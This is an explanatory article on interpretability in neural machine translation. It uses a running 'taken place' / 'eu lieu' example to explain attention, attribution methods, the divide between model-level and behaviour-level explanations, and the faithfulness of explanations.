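# Interpretability of neural machine translation: model-level and behaviour-level explanations

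## How a neural translation system chooses each word

Neural machine translation (NMT) uses a neural network to predict the target sentence one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. By the time Stahlberg (2019) surveyed the field in *Neural Machine Translation*, NMT had largely replaced statistical machine translation, the count-based approach that had dominated research for decades.

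The change from statistical to neural translation made systems better but harder to understand. A statistical system had a language model to keep the output fluent, a separate translation model to tie it to the source, and many hand-designed features. People could trace a phrase to the component that supplied it. In NMT, as Lena Voita explains in *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out*, a single network learns the whole task from parallel text (sentences paired with their translations), and no one specifies which skills it should learn or which parts of the network should perform them.

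Interpretability research tries to recover some of the lost visibility. Some of this work studies what a network's internal parts encode or do across many inputs, and some asks why one input led to one output. Following either kind requires knowing a little about how the system works, which a short example can show. A system translates "It has always taken place." into French as "Elle a toujours eu lieu." Word for word, the French is "She has always had place". *Avoir lieu*, "to have place", is the French idiom for "to take place".

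### A product of next-token probabilities

Call the source sentence x and the target sentence y, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. An NMT model assigns a probability to the whole translation by multiplying one probability per token:

P(y | x) = ∏ⱼ P(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁, x)

Each factor depends on the source sentence and on the target prefix, the part of the translation already produced. The factor for "lieu" is the probability of "lieu" given the English sentence and the prefix "Elle a toujours eu". The formula is only the chain rule of probability and assumes nothing about language, so the part worth explaining is how the network computes each factor.

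Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Elle" a probability of 0.4, "a" 0.9, "toujours" 0.8, "eu" 0.7, "lieu" 0.95, the full stop 0.95, and the marker that ends the sentence 0.99. The product is about 0.18. "Elle" has the lowest probability because the English "it" has no gender, and "Il" or "Cela" could take its place. Such products shrink quickly as sentences grow, so researchers usually work with the log-probability, the sum of the factors' logarithms, which is about −1.71 here. Perplexity, for which lower is better, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, about 1.28 here. A model that spread its probability evenly over ten tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 10.

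At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate search procedure turns those probabilities into text. Greedy search takes the most probable token each time. Beam search keeps several partial translations and returns the one with the best overall score. Its translations tend to be plainer than human ones, with fewer rare words and less reordering.

During training, the prefix at every position comes from the human translation, even if the network would have chosen different tokens. This is called teacher forcing. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the correct next token more probable. In use, there is no human translation, so the prefix consists of the model's own earlier choices, including any mistakes.

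### Attention as a weighted average

A network can only compute with numbers, so it represents each token as an embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers. The model stores one embedding for every token in its vocabulary. The embeddings start out random, and training adjusts them along with all the other weights, so tokens with similar uses can end up with similar vectors.

Early NMT systems had an encoder, which compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and a decoder, which generated the translation from that vector. They translated long sentences badly. Stahlberg recounts that researchers blamed the fixed length, since a vector large enough for five words may be too small for fifty. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues removed this limit in 2015 with attention. Their encoder keeps one vector per source token, and at each step the decoder computes a new weighted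 average of those vectors, with weights that depend on what it is about to produce.

In the usual notation, the decoder's current state supplies a query, and each source token supplies a key and a value. The similarity between query and key decides how much of each value enters the average:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, d is the length of a key vector, and softmax turns any set of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Take three words of the example, "always", "taken" and "place", as the decoder is about to produce "lieu". Let the query be (1, 2), and leave out the division by √d for now. The numbers are again invented.

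| Source word | Key | Score (query · key) | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | (2, −1) | 0 | 0.090 | (4, 0) |
| taken | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |
| place | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.665 | (2, 4) |

The output is 0.090 × (4, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2) + 0.665 × (2, 4), or about (1.69, 3.15), which comes mostly from the value for "place". Dividing the scores by √2 first would make the weights more even, at 0.14, 0.28 and 0.58. This division helps because dot products of long vectors grow large, and large scores would put nearly all the weight on a single word.

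When the weights are arranged in a grid, with a row for each target token and a column for each source token, they look much like a word alignment, which records which source words correspond to which target words. Stahlberg shows such a grid for "history is a great teacher" and its German translation. High weights link "is" to "ist" and "great" to "großer", although nobody had trained the system to align words. Researchers disagree widely about whether a high weight also explains why the system chose a word.

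Researchers score alignments with the alignment error rate (AER), which compares a machine's links with links that human annotators marked as sure or possible. If A is the set of the machine's links, S the set of sure links, and P the set of sure and possible links together, then AER = 1 − (|A∩S| + |A∩P|) / (|A| + |S|), and lower is better. In the running example, annotators would probably mark "It"–"Elle", "has"–"a" and "always"–"toujours" as sure, and every pairing of "taken" and "place" with "eu" and "lieu" as possible, because the idioms match only as wholes. A machine that proposed the three sure links, two possible links ("taken"–"eu" and "place"–"lieu") and one wrong link ("has"–"eu") would have an AER of 0.11.

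### Inside a Transformer

In 2017, a team at Google introduced the Transformer, a network built almost entirely from attention. In each of the encoder's stacked layers, self-attention first lets every source token draw on every other one, with queries, keys and values all coming from the same sentence. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the hidden units of this feed-forward network.

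Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel. Each computation, called an attention head, has its own learned way of forming queries, keys and values, so one head can link verbs to their subjects while another attends to the previous word. A typical translation encoder has 48 heads, according to Voita, with eight in each of six layers.

The decoder's layers have the same parts as the encoder's, plus cross-attention, which sits between self-attention and the feed-forward network and lets the decoder read the encoded source sentence. The decoder's self-attention covers only the target prefix, because later tokens do not exist yet. In cross-attention, the queries come from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the encoder's final layer. In an encoder-decoder Transformer, information about the English words can reach the French ones only through cross-attention.

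Attention and feed-forward blocks add to the vector at a position rather than overwriting it. If h is the vector, a layer computes h + Attention(h) and then adds the feed-forward output to the result, with some rescaling. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and it matters for interpretability because they can examine what each head or layer contributed to it. At the step that yields "lieu", the stream begins as the embedding of "eu", the last token of the prefix. The layers have to change this embedding into a vector that gives "lieu" the top score when the model compares it with every token in the vocabulary after the final layer. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

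### Translating from a prompt

A typical large language model (LLM) is a decoder-only Transformer trained to continue text. It translates by continuing a prompt that consists of an instruction, such as "Translate into French", followed by the English sentence. The factorised probability still holds, with the whole prompt in place of x. Because the model has no encoder, it has no cross-attention, and self-attention covers the instruction, the source and the target prefix in one sequence.

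An encoder's vector for "taken" can already reflect the word "place" that follows it. In a decoder-only model, each position uses only the words up to that point, so the model can't combine the two words of the idiom until it reaches "place", and it may do so only later, while generating the French.

*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a current model of this type from Cohere. It has 218 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active for each token, because each token passes through only some of the feed-forward blocks. Its training goes well beyond teacher forcing on parallel text. The developers trained it on example outputs in two rounds, then on pairs of better and worse translations, then by reinforcement learning with another LLM as the judge, and then briefly on pairs again. Its quality score on the previous year's test data rose from 71.3 after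 the first round to 81.8 after the last stage. The reinforcement learning step did not raise the average score, and it hurt some languages with little training data, where the judge was weak. The developers also varied the wording of the instruction, because they found that a model trained on one fixed phrasing overfits to it.

Some systems add a further stage after generating the tokens. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, prompt an LLM for a series of candidate translations and then have LLMs vote on pairs of candidates. The words in the final translation therefore depend on the vote as well as on the next-token probabilities.

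### Which systems lead

BLEU was the standard automatic measure of translation quality for about two decades. It scores the overlap between a translation and a reference from 0 to 100. For each sequence length from one to four words, it calculates the proportion of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of these four proportions and penalises output that is too short. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, but single-sentence scores illustrate how it works. Against the reference "Elle a toujours eu lieu.", the output "Il a toujours eu lieu." scores 76. The output "Cela s'est toujours produit." is a good translation but scores 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

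LLM judges now agree with human ratings more closely than BLEU does. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reprints results from the evaluation task at WMT26, the 2026 Conference on Machine Translation. On the task's combined measure of agreement with human ratings, a BLEU variant scored 0.725, while the best official entry, which prompts the LLM Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 0.830.

Human ratings are still the most reliable basis for ranking translation systems. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) assessed 60 systems and had professional annotators mark errors for half of the 30 language pairs. Google's LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and won in 14 pairs. Most of the teams had also used LLMs, usually by fine-tuning one. The human reference translations reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs. Annotators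 are worth their cost because automatic rankings can be misleading. Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic rankings in all but one pair, but the annotators placed it considerably lower.

The 2026 scores are consistent with this. When an LLM judged translations of the WMT26 test set, North Small Translate scored 83.6, DeepL's newest system 81.4 and Google Translate 68.2. But on an older test set scored with xCOMET, a neural metric, the three were within about a point of each other. The conference programme, reproduced on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, lists many fine-tuned LLMs and teams of LLM agents, but only one system built from dictionaries and hand-written rules.

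LLMs now lead, but they overtook encoder-decoder systems only recently and not in every setting. In 2023, GPT-4 still ranked below encoder-decoder systems when translating from English into Czech and Russian. A paper in the 2026 *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* of the European Association for Machine Translation tested systems that had only 358 previously translated sentences to adapt to. ModernMT, a dedicated NMT service, kept an overall advantage, although Gemini Pro beat it in six of 14 languages. Much of the interpretability literature was written when encoder-decoder systems led, and its findings do not necessarily apply to a model without cross-attention.

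### Two questions about "lieu"

A literal translator might have written "Elle a toujours pris place", which is good French but means "She has always taken her seat". The system produced "eu lieu" instead, which raises two different questions.

We can ask what the network has learned about such sentences in general. Perhaps its vectors represent "taken place" as a unit, or one of its heads regularly links a participle to the noun that completes the idiom. An answer has to hold across many sentences, not just this one.

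The system may have written "lieu" here because of the source word "place", but "taken" matters too, since "place" alone could have become "endroit". The French prefix "Elle a toujours eu" also matters, but "raison" (she has always been right) or "peur" (she has always been afraid) could follow it as readily as "lieu", so the choice must also have depended on the English. Attribution methods give each of these words a numerical share in the outcome. Showing that a network encodes the idiom "take place" somewhere in its layers would not be enough to explain this particular "lieu", because the network might have produced it by another route.

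## Two kinds of explanation and what makes either one faithful

A model-level explanation describes what a model's internal parts encode or do across many inputs. These parts may be layers, attention heads, neurons or the vectors at a given position. A behaviour-level explanation describes why a particular input led to a particular output, such as why the system wrote "lieu" in a given sentence. The output is usually one token, and the explanation accounts for its probability given the source sentence and the target prefix.

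*On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019) is a model-level study. One of its questions is whether the vectors inside translation models capture morphology, the grammatical form of words, which we could not determine by examining a single sentence.

He, Tu and colleagues (2019) gave both the running example and a behaviour-level explanation of it in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*. They scored how much each English word contributed to the probability of each French word in a Transformer's translation. For "lieu", "place" scored 0.45, "It" 0.19, "taken" 0.11, "has" and "always" 0.09 each, and the full stop −0.05, meaning that it lowered the probability of "lieu". "Place" also contributed more to "eu" (0.42) than "taken" did (0.24), although a reader matching the sentences word for word would pair "eu" with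 "taken".

### Where the division comes from

The two-way division in translation research also comes from He and colleagues. They wrote that earlier work had taken two "complementary" perspectives, interpreting internal representations and understanding input-output behaviour, and that most of it had focused on representations. They chose to study behaviour, partly because learned representations may depend on a model's architecture, so findings about one architecture might not apply to another. They tested their method on a Transformer and on the older recurrent network with attention.

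Stahlberg made a similar distinction in the same year, using different names. In "post-hoc interpretability", researchers treat the network as a black box and try to understand the target tokens in terms of the source tokens. In "model-intrinsic interpretability", they try to understand what individual neurons or layers do.

Labels for the two kinds of explanation have varied since. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, distinguish work on what knowledge a model encodes from work on why it makes certain predictions. In one of their examples, a translation model encodes the syntax tree of the source sentence but may not use it to translate.

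Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use "model-level" differently, to mean an explanation of the network alone rather than the whole software system, which includes the search procedure and any tools. The 0.45 for "place" is model-level in their sense because it explains a probability that the network computed. The distinction matters for translation because an explanation of the probability of "lieu" doesn't explain why beam search, or a vote among several candidates, kept the translation that contained it.

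### Scope, access and design

Surveys sort explanations by several other pairs of terms, and it is easy to mistake one of these pairs for the division between model-level and behaviour-level explanations.

A local explanation covers one input, and a global one covers the model's behaviour over the data in general. Behaviour-level explanations are local, but a global explanation need not mention the network's parts. For example, He et al. found that nouns were more important in translation from Chinese into English, and prepositions in translation from English into French and Japanese. This finding is global but not model-level, because it summarises many behaviour-level explanations about input words.

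"White-box" and "black-box" describe how much access a method has to the model. A white-box method uses the model's weights, gradients or activations, while a black-box method uses only its inputs and outputs.

"Intrinsic" and "post-hoc" usually distinguish methods by whether the model was designed to be interpretable. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) say that intrinsic methods depend on such a model, while post-hoc methods explain a model after training. A probe trained on the hidden vectors of an ordinary translation model is post-hoc in this sense, yet Stahlberg classes such probes as "model-intrinsic". Madsen, Reddy and Chandar acknowledge that the terminology is not standardised. Lyu and colleagues point out that some classifications treat "local", "global" and "example-based" as three classes of explanation, although the terms do not describe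 the same property.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar avoid much of this confusion by arranging methods in a grid. The rows range from explanations of a single prediction to explanations of the whole model, and the columns show how much information about the model a method uses. A smaller version of the grid, with translation examples, shows that the division between model-level and behaviour-level explanations mixes what a method explains with how much information it uses.

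| Thing to explain | Evidence from inputs and outputs only | Evidence from inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Delete "place" and see how far the probability of "lieu" falls | Trace the probability of "lieu" back to the English words with gradients |
| A pattern across many inputs | Check gender agreement in hundreds of specially written sentences | Train a probe to read grammatical gender from the encoder's vectors |

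"Understanding input-output behaviour" seems to describe the top left cell, and "interpreting internal representations" the bottom right. Under the definitions above, the label depends on what is being explained, so both cells in the top row hold behaviour-level explanations, whatever evidence they use.

The bottom left cell is still hard to classify. Lyu and colleagues count specially written test sentences among the ways of finding out what a model knows, so they are indirect evidence for a model-level claim. But a researcher who reports only the success rate on those sentences describes the system's behaviour without explaining it at either level.

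### Hard cases

A cross-attention map for one sentence shows what one internal part of the model did on a single input. It accurately records that, at the step for "lieu", an attention head gave "place" a weight of, say, 0.665. One such map is at most a data point for a model-level explanation. People often read it as "the system wrote 'lieu' because of 'place'", which is a behaviour-level explanation and may be false. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) tests this reading by looking for contradictory weights that yield the same output.

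The literature classifies attention inconsistently. Stahlberg discusses it as model-intrinsic, but He et al. list attention weights from the Transformer's last layer among the black-box methods they compare with their own, although reading those weights requires access to the model's internals. They explain that they use the weights in place of a true black-box method, which they judged complicated to implement and whose scores closely resemble attention.

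Integrated gradients, the method that produced the 0.45 for "place", is white-box because it needs access to gradients inside the network. Its explanation is behaviour-level because it explains one output. He and colleagues likewise say they want to open the black box to understand behaviour better.

Relevance propagation is harder to classify. It takes a number the network has computed and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it among the units while keeping the total constant. If the number is an output token's score, the method gives each input token's contribution to that score. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) uses the method this way to give behaviour-level explanations.

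He and colleagues classify a 2017 study by Ding and colleagues, which applied relevance propagation to NMT, under the interpretation of hidden units. Stahlberg calls relevance propagation a post-hoc method but lists the same study as model-intrinsic. Both classifications are probably due to what the study measured. According to *Neural Machine Translation: A Review of Methods, Resources, and Tools* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a survey that doesn't use the two-way division, Ding and colleagues calculated how much each context word contributed to arbitrary hidden states. Relevance propagation can start from a hidden state or an output token, so using it doesn't determine which kind of explanation a study gives.

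Activation patching raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "It has always taken time.", copies the output of one attention head, and pastes it into the run on "It has always taken place." with the prefix "Elle a toujours eu" unchanged. In an invented result, the probability of "lieu" falls from 0.95 to 0.60, so the patch has an effect of 0.35. For a component c, an input x and a replacement activation h̃, the general formula is:

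effect of c = diff( f(x), f(x | do(fᶜ(x) = h̃)) )

Here f(x) is the model's output, fᶜ(x) is the component's normal activation, and "do" means that the researcher replaces that activation with the new value. The difference is often between probabilities or between logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives this formula and classes both patching and the attribution of outputs to input words as "behavior localization".

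That grouping is right for a single sentence, where patching gives a behaviour-level explanation that names a head, rather than a word, as a cause. If the researcher repeats the same measurement on hundreds of idioms and concludes that the head supplies their nouns, that generalisation is a model-level explanation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of either kind can convince people and still misdescribe the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) therefore distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who relies on a convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend.

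Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference between faithfulness and plausibility with two extremes. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation but would convince nobody. If one instead asked people which words they would have relied on and presented their answers as the explanation of the model, it would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with how the model works.

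Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of an explanation's faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of the explanation, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model. They also exclude answers supplied by human annotators, since these reflect what the model should have done.

For translation, this means that agreement with human word alignments doesn't show that attribution scores are faithful. A researcher could convert the scores into alignments and compute their AER against human ones, but a low AER would show only that the scores match people's expectations. The 0.42 that links "place" to "eu" may be an error of the attribution method or a fact about how this Transformer handles the idiom, and comparing it with a human alignment can't show which.

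Deciding what a test of faithfulness should measure is harder. Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in 2020, and Lyu and colleagues still found none in 2024. Jacovi and Goldberg did identify three assumptions behind the tests in use, without necessarily endorsing them.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method would then be unfaithful if it gave different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption because different sorting algorithms can return the same list through different steps. Similarly, one translation model could store "take place" as a unit while another assembled it word by word, and the two might translate every sentence identically. Finding such hidden differences is much of the purpose of model-level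 research, so a test that assumes they don't exist is poorly suited to evaluating it.

Under the prediction assumption, a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The explanation of "lieu" would be suspect if it changed completely when "always" became "often". Jacovi and Goldberg note that this assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because proving it would require checking a very large number of inputs.

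Maps of word scores rely on the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. But the contributions may not be independent. In the running example, "taken" and "place" are translated as *avoir lieu* only when they appear together, so deleting either one might remove most of the probability of "lieu". If each deletion lowered that probability from 0.95 to 0.15, the two words' apparent contributions would add up to 1.6, more than the original 0.95.

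Researchers have mostly used these assumptions to show that some method is not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive, because every explanation simplifies the model and so will always fail to match it on some inputs. They want faithfulness to be judged by degree, which could vary across models, tasks and regions of the input space, down to a single input.

### Agreement with valid interventions

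In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. Their definition has two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the explanation's scores predict the effects of the interventions to within ξ, that is, |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the observed change in a token's logit and Δ̂ is the change predicted from the scores alone. Validity means that training has prepared the model for the altered states that the interventions produce.

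We can test the score of 0.45 for "place" using probabilities instead of logits. He and colleagues calculated the score against a baseline in which every word's embedding is zero. One natural prediction is that replacing the embedding of "place" with zeros will lower the probability of "lieu" by about 0.45. If the probability actually falls by 0.60, the prediction is off by 0.15, so it passes at a tolerance of 0.2 but fails at 0.1.

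The experiment may not be valid, however, because ordinary training doesn't include words with all-zero embeddings, so the model's output might have little to do with the usual role of "place". Replacing "place" with "time" would give a normal English sentence, but it would measure the difference between two words, not the effect of having no word there.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues criticize most methods for explaining a model after training. They argue that probes fall short on agreement because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. They say gradient methods also fall short on agreement, because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes when people usually care about removing a word, and that methods that delete or replace words fall short on validity. I read these verdicts as claims about what the methods guarantee, since a particular gradient score may still predict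 the effect of an intervention well.

The team also has a stake in these conditions, since it comes from Guide Labs, which trained its own model, Steerling-8B, to meet them. But the definition doesn't depend on how good Steerling-8B is, and other researchers can run the interventions on any model whose internals they can access.

### Whether one scale can rank both kinds

This definition covers changes to both input words and internal activations, so it looks like a common scale. Suppose that, according to a model-level explanation, a particular head handles the nouns in idioms, and that an attribution assigns 0.45 of "lieu" to "place". With an estimate of the head's effect, a researcher can predict how far the score for "lieu" will fall without the head. The researcher can also use the attribution to predict how far it will fall without "place", and the errors in both predictions are in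 the same unit.

The errors of the two explanations concern different interventions. Word scores might correctly predict the effect of every word deletion but not help predict the effects of intervening on attention heads. A fair ranking would need interventions for which both explanations yield predictions, and the choice of interventions could determine which one ranks higher.

The two kinds of claim also differ in scope. If a probe recovers grammatical gender from 95% of a model's vectors, that result is an average over some population of sentences and may not hold for a particular sentence. An attribution concerns a single output, and may be accurate for "lieu" even if the same method fails on the next sentence. Researchers can evaluate an attribution method more broadly by averaging its errors over a test set, and they can check a model-level claim on a single sentence.

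A low average error can hide large errors on some sentences. If a model-level explanation's predictions are off by 0.05 on 900 sentences and by 0.5 on another 100, its mean error is 0.095. An attribution method that is off by 0.1 on every sentence has a slightly higher mean error, but it is safer for someone who has to rely on the explanation of a single translation.

A more serious obstacle is that some model-level claims predict no change in the output. "The encoder's vectors contain grammatical gender" can be true even if the decoder never uses that information. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models encoded tense and number although neither was relevant to their task. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues treat this gap between encoding and use as a failure of agreement, but a probe's result fails in that way only if someone presents it as a claim that the model uses the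 information. Deleting the information and observing the output would test that claim. The probe's accuracy can't serve as a faithfulness score either, because it measures agreement with labels that usually come from people or their tools.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a pattern of activations a representation of a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and patching in the pattern from another input can mislead the model. For gender, a probe might show that the information is present, and a drop in translation quality after its removal would show that the model uses it. Patching in the pattern for a feminine noun should then make "Elle" more likely where "Il" was correct. The last two tests measure effects on outputs, so this standard requires behavioural evidence for a model-level claim.

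They also distinguish two senses of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. Explanatory faithfulness doesn't apply to a list of word scores, which has no intermediate steps to compare, and behavioural faithfulness doesn't apply to a probe's accuracy, which yields no translations.

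Model-level explanations carry an additional risk: they often attach human labels to internal parts, and those labels may be wrong. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues imagine a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. A researcher might predict the exact effect of changing this variable and still describe it wrongly. Word scores avoid this problem because they apply to words already in the sentence.

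Lyu and colleagues reviewed more than 110 methods and declined to say which family is the most faithful, because the methods within each family differ so much. The same caution seems right for model-level and behaviour-level explanations. Researchers can use one scale to compare claims about what would change an output, whether they concern words or attention heads, but can't use it to rank those claims against claims about what a network merely encodes.

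### Complements or rivals

The two kinds are arguably complementary because people need answers to both questions. *From Insights to Impact* (Sarti, 2026) summarises a thesis on translation that uses both kinds. One of its methods, PECoRe, finds output tokens that depend on the wider context and attributes them to particular context words. It exposed gender-agreement errors that arose when systems linked a pronoun to the wrong word.

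In another part of the thesis, Sarti and colleagues changed the style of literary translations with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can often interpret. Probing experiments suggested that this technique and prompting with example translations work through similar internal mechanisms. Attribution could not have shown that similarity, and the probes would not have revealed which word misled a system about a pronoun.

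The two kinds of explanation seem most like rivals when both are used to explain the same token. A defender of attribution can cite He and colleagues' worry that representations depend on the architecture, and add that a network may not use what it encodes. On this view, a probe has not yet explained any translation. A defender of model-level work can reply that word scores leave out the process. The model that stores "take place" as a unit and the one that assembles it could both give "place" a score of 0.45, and a researcher would need to know which was which to repair a faulty idiom. Ayonrinde and Jaburi side with this reply, since they don't think matching outputs are enough if the steps differ.

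Part of this dispute is about what people want from an explanation, and no experiment will settle that. A conflict over one token is easier to test. Suppose patching traces "lieu" to a head that reads mainly from "taken", while an attribution gives most of the credit to "place". A researcher can change each English word in turn and measure how far the probability of "lieu" falls. If it falls sharply both times, the prediction depends on having both words, and neither explanation was complete.

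## Attention weights as an explanation

Concluding from a cross-attention map that the system wrote "lieu" because of "place" costs nothing, since the network computes the weights anyway. But the conclusion depends on four premises:

1. A high weight on a position means that the decoder takes much information from it.
2. The vector at that position stands for the word there.
3. The output depends on the information that the decoder takes.
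4. No contradictory weights, peaking on a different word, would have given the same output.

Each of the first three premises can fail independently. The decoder may put its weight on a vector close to zero and so take almost nothing from it. The vector at "place" may mostly contain information the encoder gathered from "taken". The French prefix may already determine the next word, whatever the decoder takes from the source sentence. The fourth premise is a check on the whole conclusion, because if the weights could have peaked elsewhere without changing the word, that peak was not necessary to produce it.

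### Attention and word alignment

People have read attention weights as an explanation since NMT systems first used attention. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio plotted the weights as "soft" alignments between English and French. Most of the weight lay along the diagonal, and the exceptions made sense. For example, when translating "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the system jumped ahead to "Area" and then moved back one word at a time.

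They also gave an example in which a useful weight is not an alignment. In French, "the" can be *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'*, depending on the noun, so a system can't translate "the man" as *l'homme* from "the" alone. A conventional alignment would link *l'* only to "the", but their system could also draw on "man". A weight on "man" would then be a good explanation of *l'*, even though it would be a poor alignment.

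The example also raises a problem for the premise that each vector stands for its own word. The encoder read the sentence in both directions, so the vector at "the" could already carry information about "man". Even if the decoder had put all its weight on "the", the noun might still have determined the article.

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with the output of fast_align, a statistical word aligner. They found that attention can link words in ways that match neither the aligner's output nor intuition, and argued that it does not serve the same function as alignment in statistical translation.

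Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, studied the mismatch in more detail, using 508 hand-aligned German–English sentence pairs. They tested two recurrent systems, counting the most attended source word as the aligned one. The simpler system had an alignment error rate of 60%. The second, which also passed each step's attention result to the next step, had a rate of 37%, close to the 31% of the statistical aligner GIZA++. The second system also translated the sentences better, scoring 27.2 BLEU against 23.9, so attention that followed alignment more closely seemed to help translation.

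This relation weakened once they separated the parts of speech. To compare all the weights with the human links, and not only the highest, they used a cross-entropy loss:

L(yₜ) = −Σᵢ Al(xᵢ, yₜ) log At(xᵢ, yₜ)

At is the attention weight on source word xᵢ, and Al divides a total of 1 equally among the source words that annotators linked to yₜ. If they linked "lieu" to both "taken" and "place", those two words would each get 0.5. The invented weights from the earlier example, 0.245 and 0.665, would then give a loss of 0.91. The lowest possible loss is 0.69, which occurs when the attention weight on each word is 0.5.

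In the better system, this loss was almost twice as high for verbs as for nouns, yet it predicted verbs more accurately. Across parts of speech in the two systems, the important factor was where the attention outside the aligned words went. Only 54% of all attention fell on aligned words. The share was 68% for nouns, 49% for verbs and 36% for particles such as "off" and "up". Of the attention for verbs that fell on other words, 16% went to adverbs (including negation) and 9% each to auxiliaries, subjects and objects.

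Ghader and Monz concluded that verbs need this context from unaligned words, and that training attention to follow alignments could make a system lose it. This is plausible, since a verb's form depends on its subject and auxiliaries. But they measured correlations and did not test whether the system used the unaligned words. Another 14% of the attention to unaligned words went to punctuation, which seems less useful as context for a verb.

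Researchers nevertheless kept using alignment to judge explanations. Ferrando's 2021 overview, *Major Breakthroughs in... Interpretability in Neural Machine Translation (IV)*, described word alignment as well suited to evaluating attributions. Later that year, *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) pointed out that alignment does not account for words the system predicts from the target prefix. *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* (Mishra, 2024) still scored the explainability of attention by its agreement with fast_align, although such agreement is evidence only of plausibility.

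### Contradictory weights

In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar looked for contradictory weights. They trained a two-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to translate German into English. At each step they noted which source position had the highest weight, altered the weights, and checked whether the decoder still chose the same token. They altered the weights at only one step at a time and kept the prefix fixed, so a change at one step could not affect the next.

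In one of the researchers' examples, the German source sentence ends "für alle verfügbar machen", or "make accessible to everyone". The system attended mostly to "verfügbar" when it produced "accessible". When the researchers removed all the attention weight from "verfügbar" and made "alle" the most attended word, the system still produced "accessible".

They tried three ways of producing contradictory weights and made four other changes to see how sensitive the decoder was. The table gives the percentage of tokens that stayed the same.

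| Change to the weights | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them | 33% | 6% |
| Make them all equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the highest | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three above | 68% | 21% |
| Set them all to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Use only the encoder's last state | 20% | 2% |
| Use only the position with the highest weight | 71% | 83% |
| Keep the highest and even out the rest | 86% | 86% |

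Function words, such as "the" and "of", made up 68% of the output, so the three contradictory settings together preserved about 53% of all tokens. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers tried only a few possible alternatives.

Moradi and colleagues attribute the difference between function words and content words to the target prefix, which matters more for function words. The prefix may also explain why some of the most frequently surviving content words survived. "Bit" survived in 88% of cases, "course" in 87% and "states" in 73%, and all three often complete a familiar English phrase.

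The end-of-sentence marker survived 94% of the time. Earlier research suggested that particular hidden units track the translation's length, and these units, rather than attention, may trigger the marker. If so, an attention map would do little to explain why a system stopped too early, a common cause of under-translation.

A good reply to these results is that the highest attention weight seems to matter a great deal for content words, and people usually consult an attention map to find out where a content word came from. Just 21% of content words survived at least one of the three contradictory settings, whereas using only the most attended position preserved 83%.

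The percentages are imperfect evidence for either side of this argument. Equal weights only weakly contradict the original ones, because the word that had the highest weight still contributes its share. If the decoder still produces "accessible" under equal weights, it may be drawing on "verfügbar" in the mixture. On the other hand, the decoder was not trained on shuffled weights, and Moradi and colleagues suspect that shuffling adds misleading noise. Some content words may have changed because the mixture was unfamiliar rather than because the decoder needed the original word.

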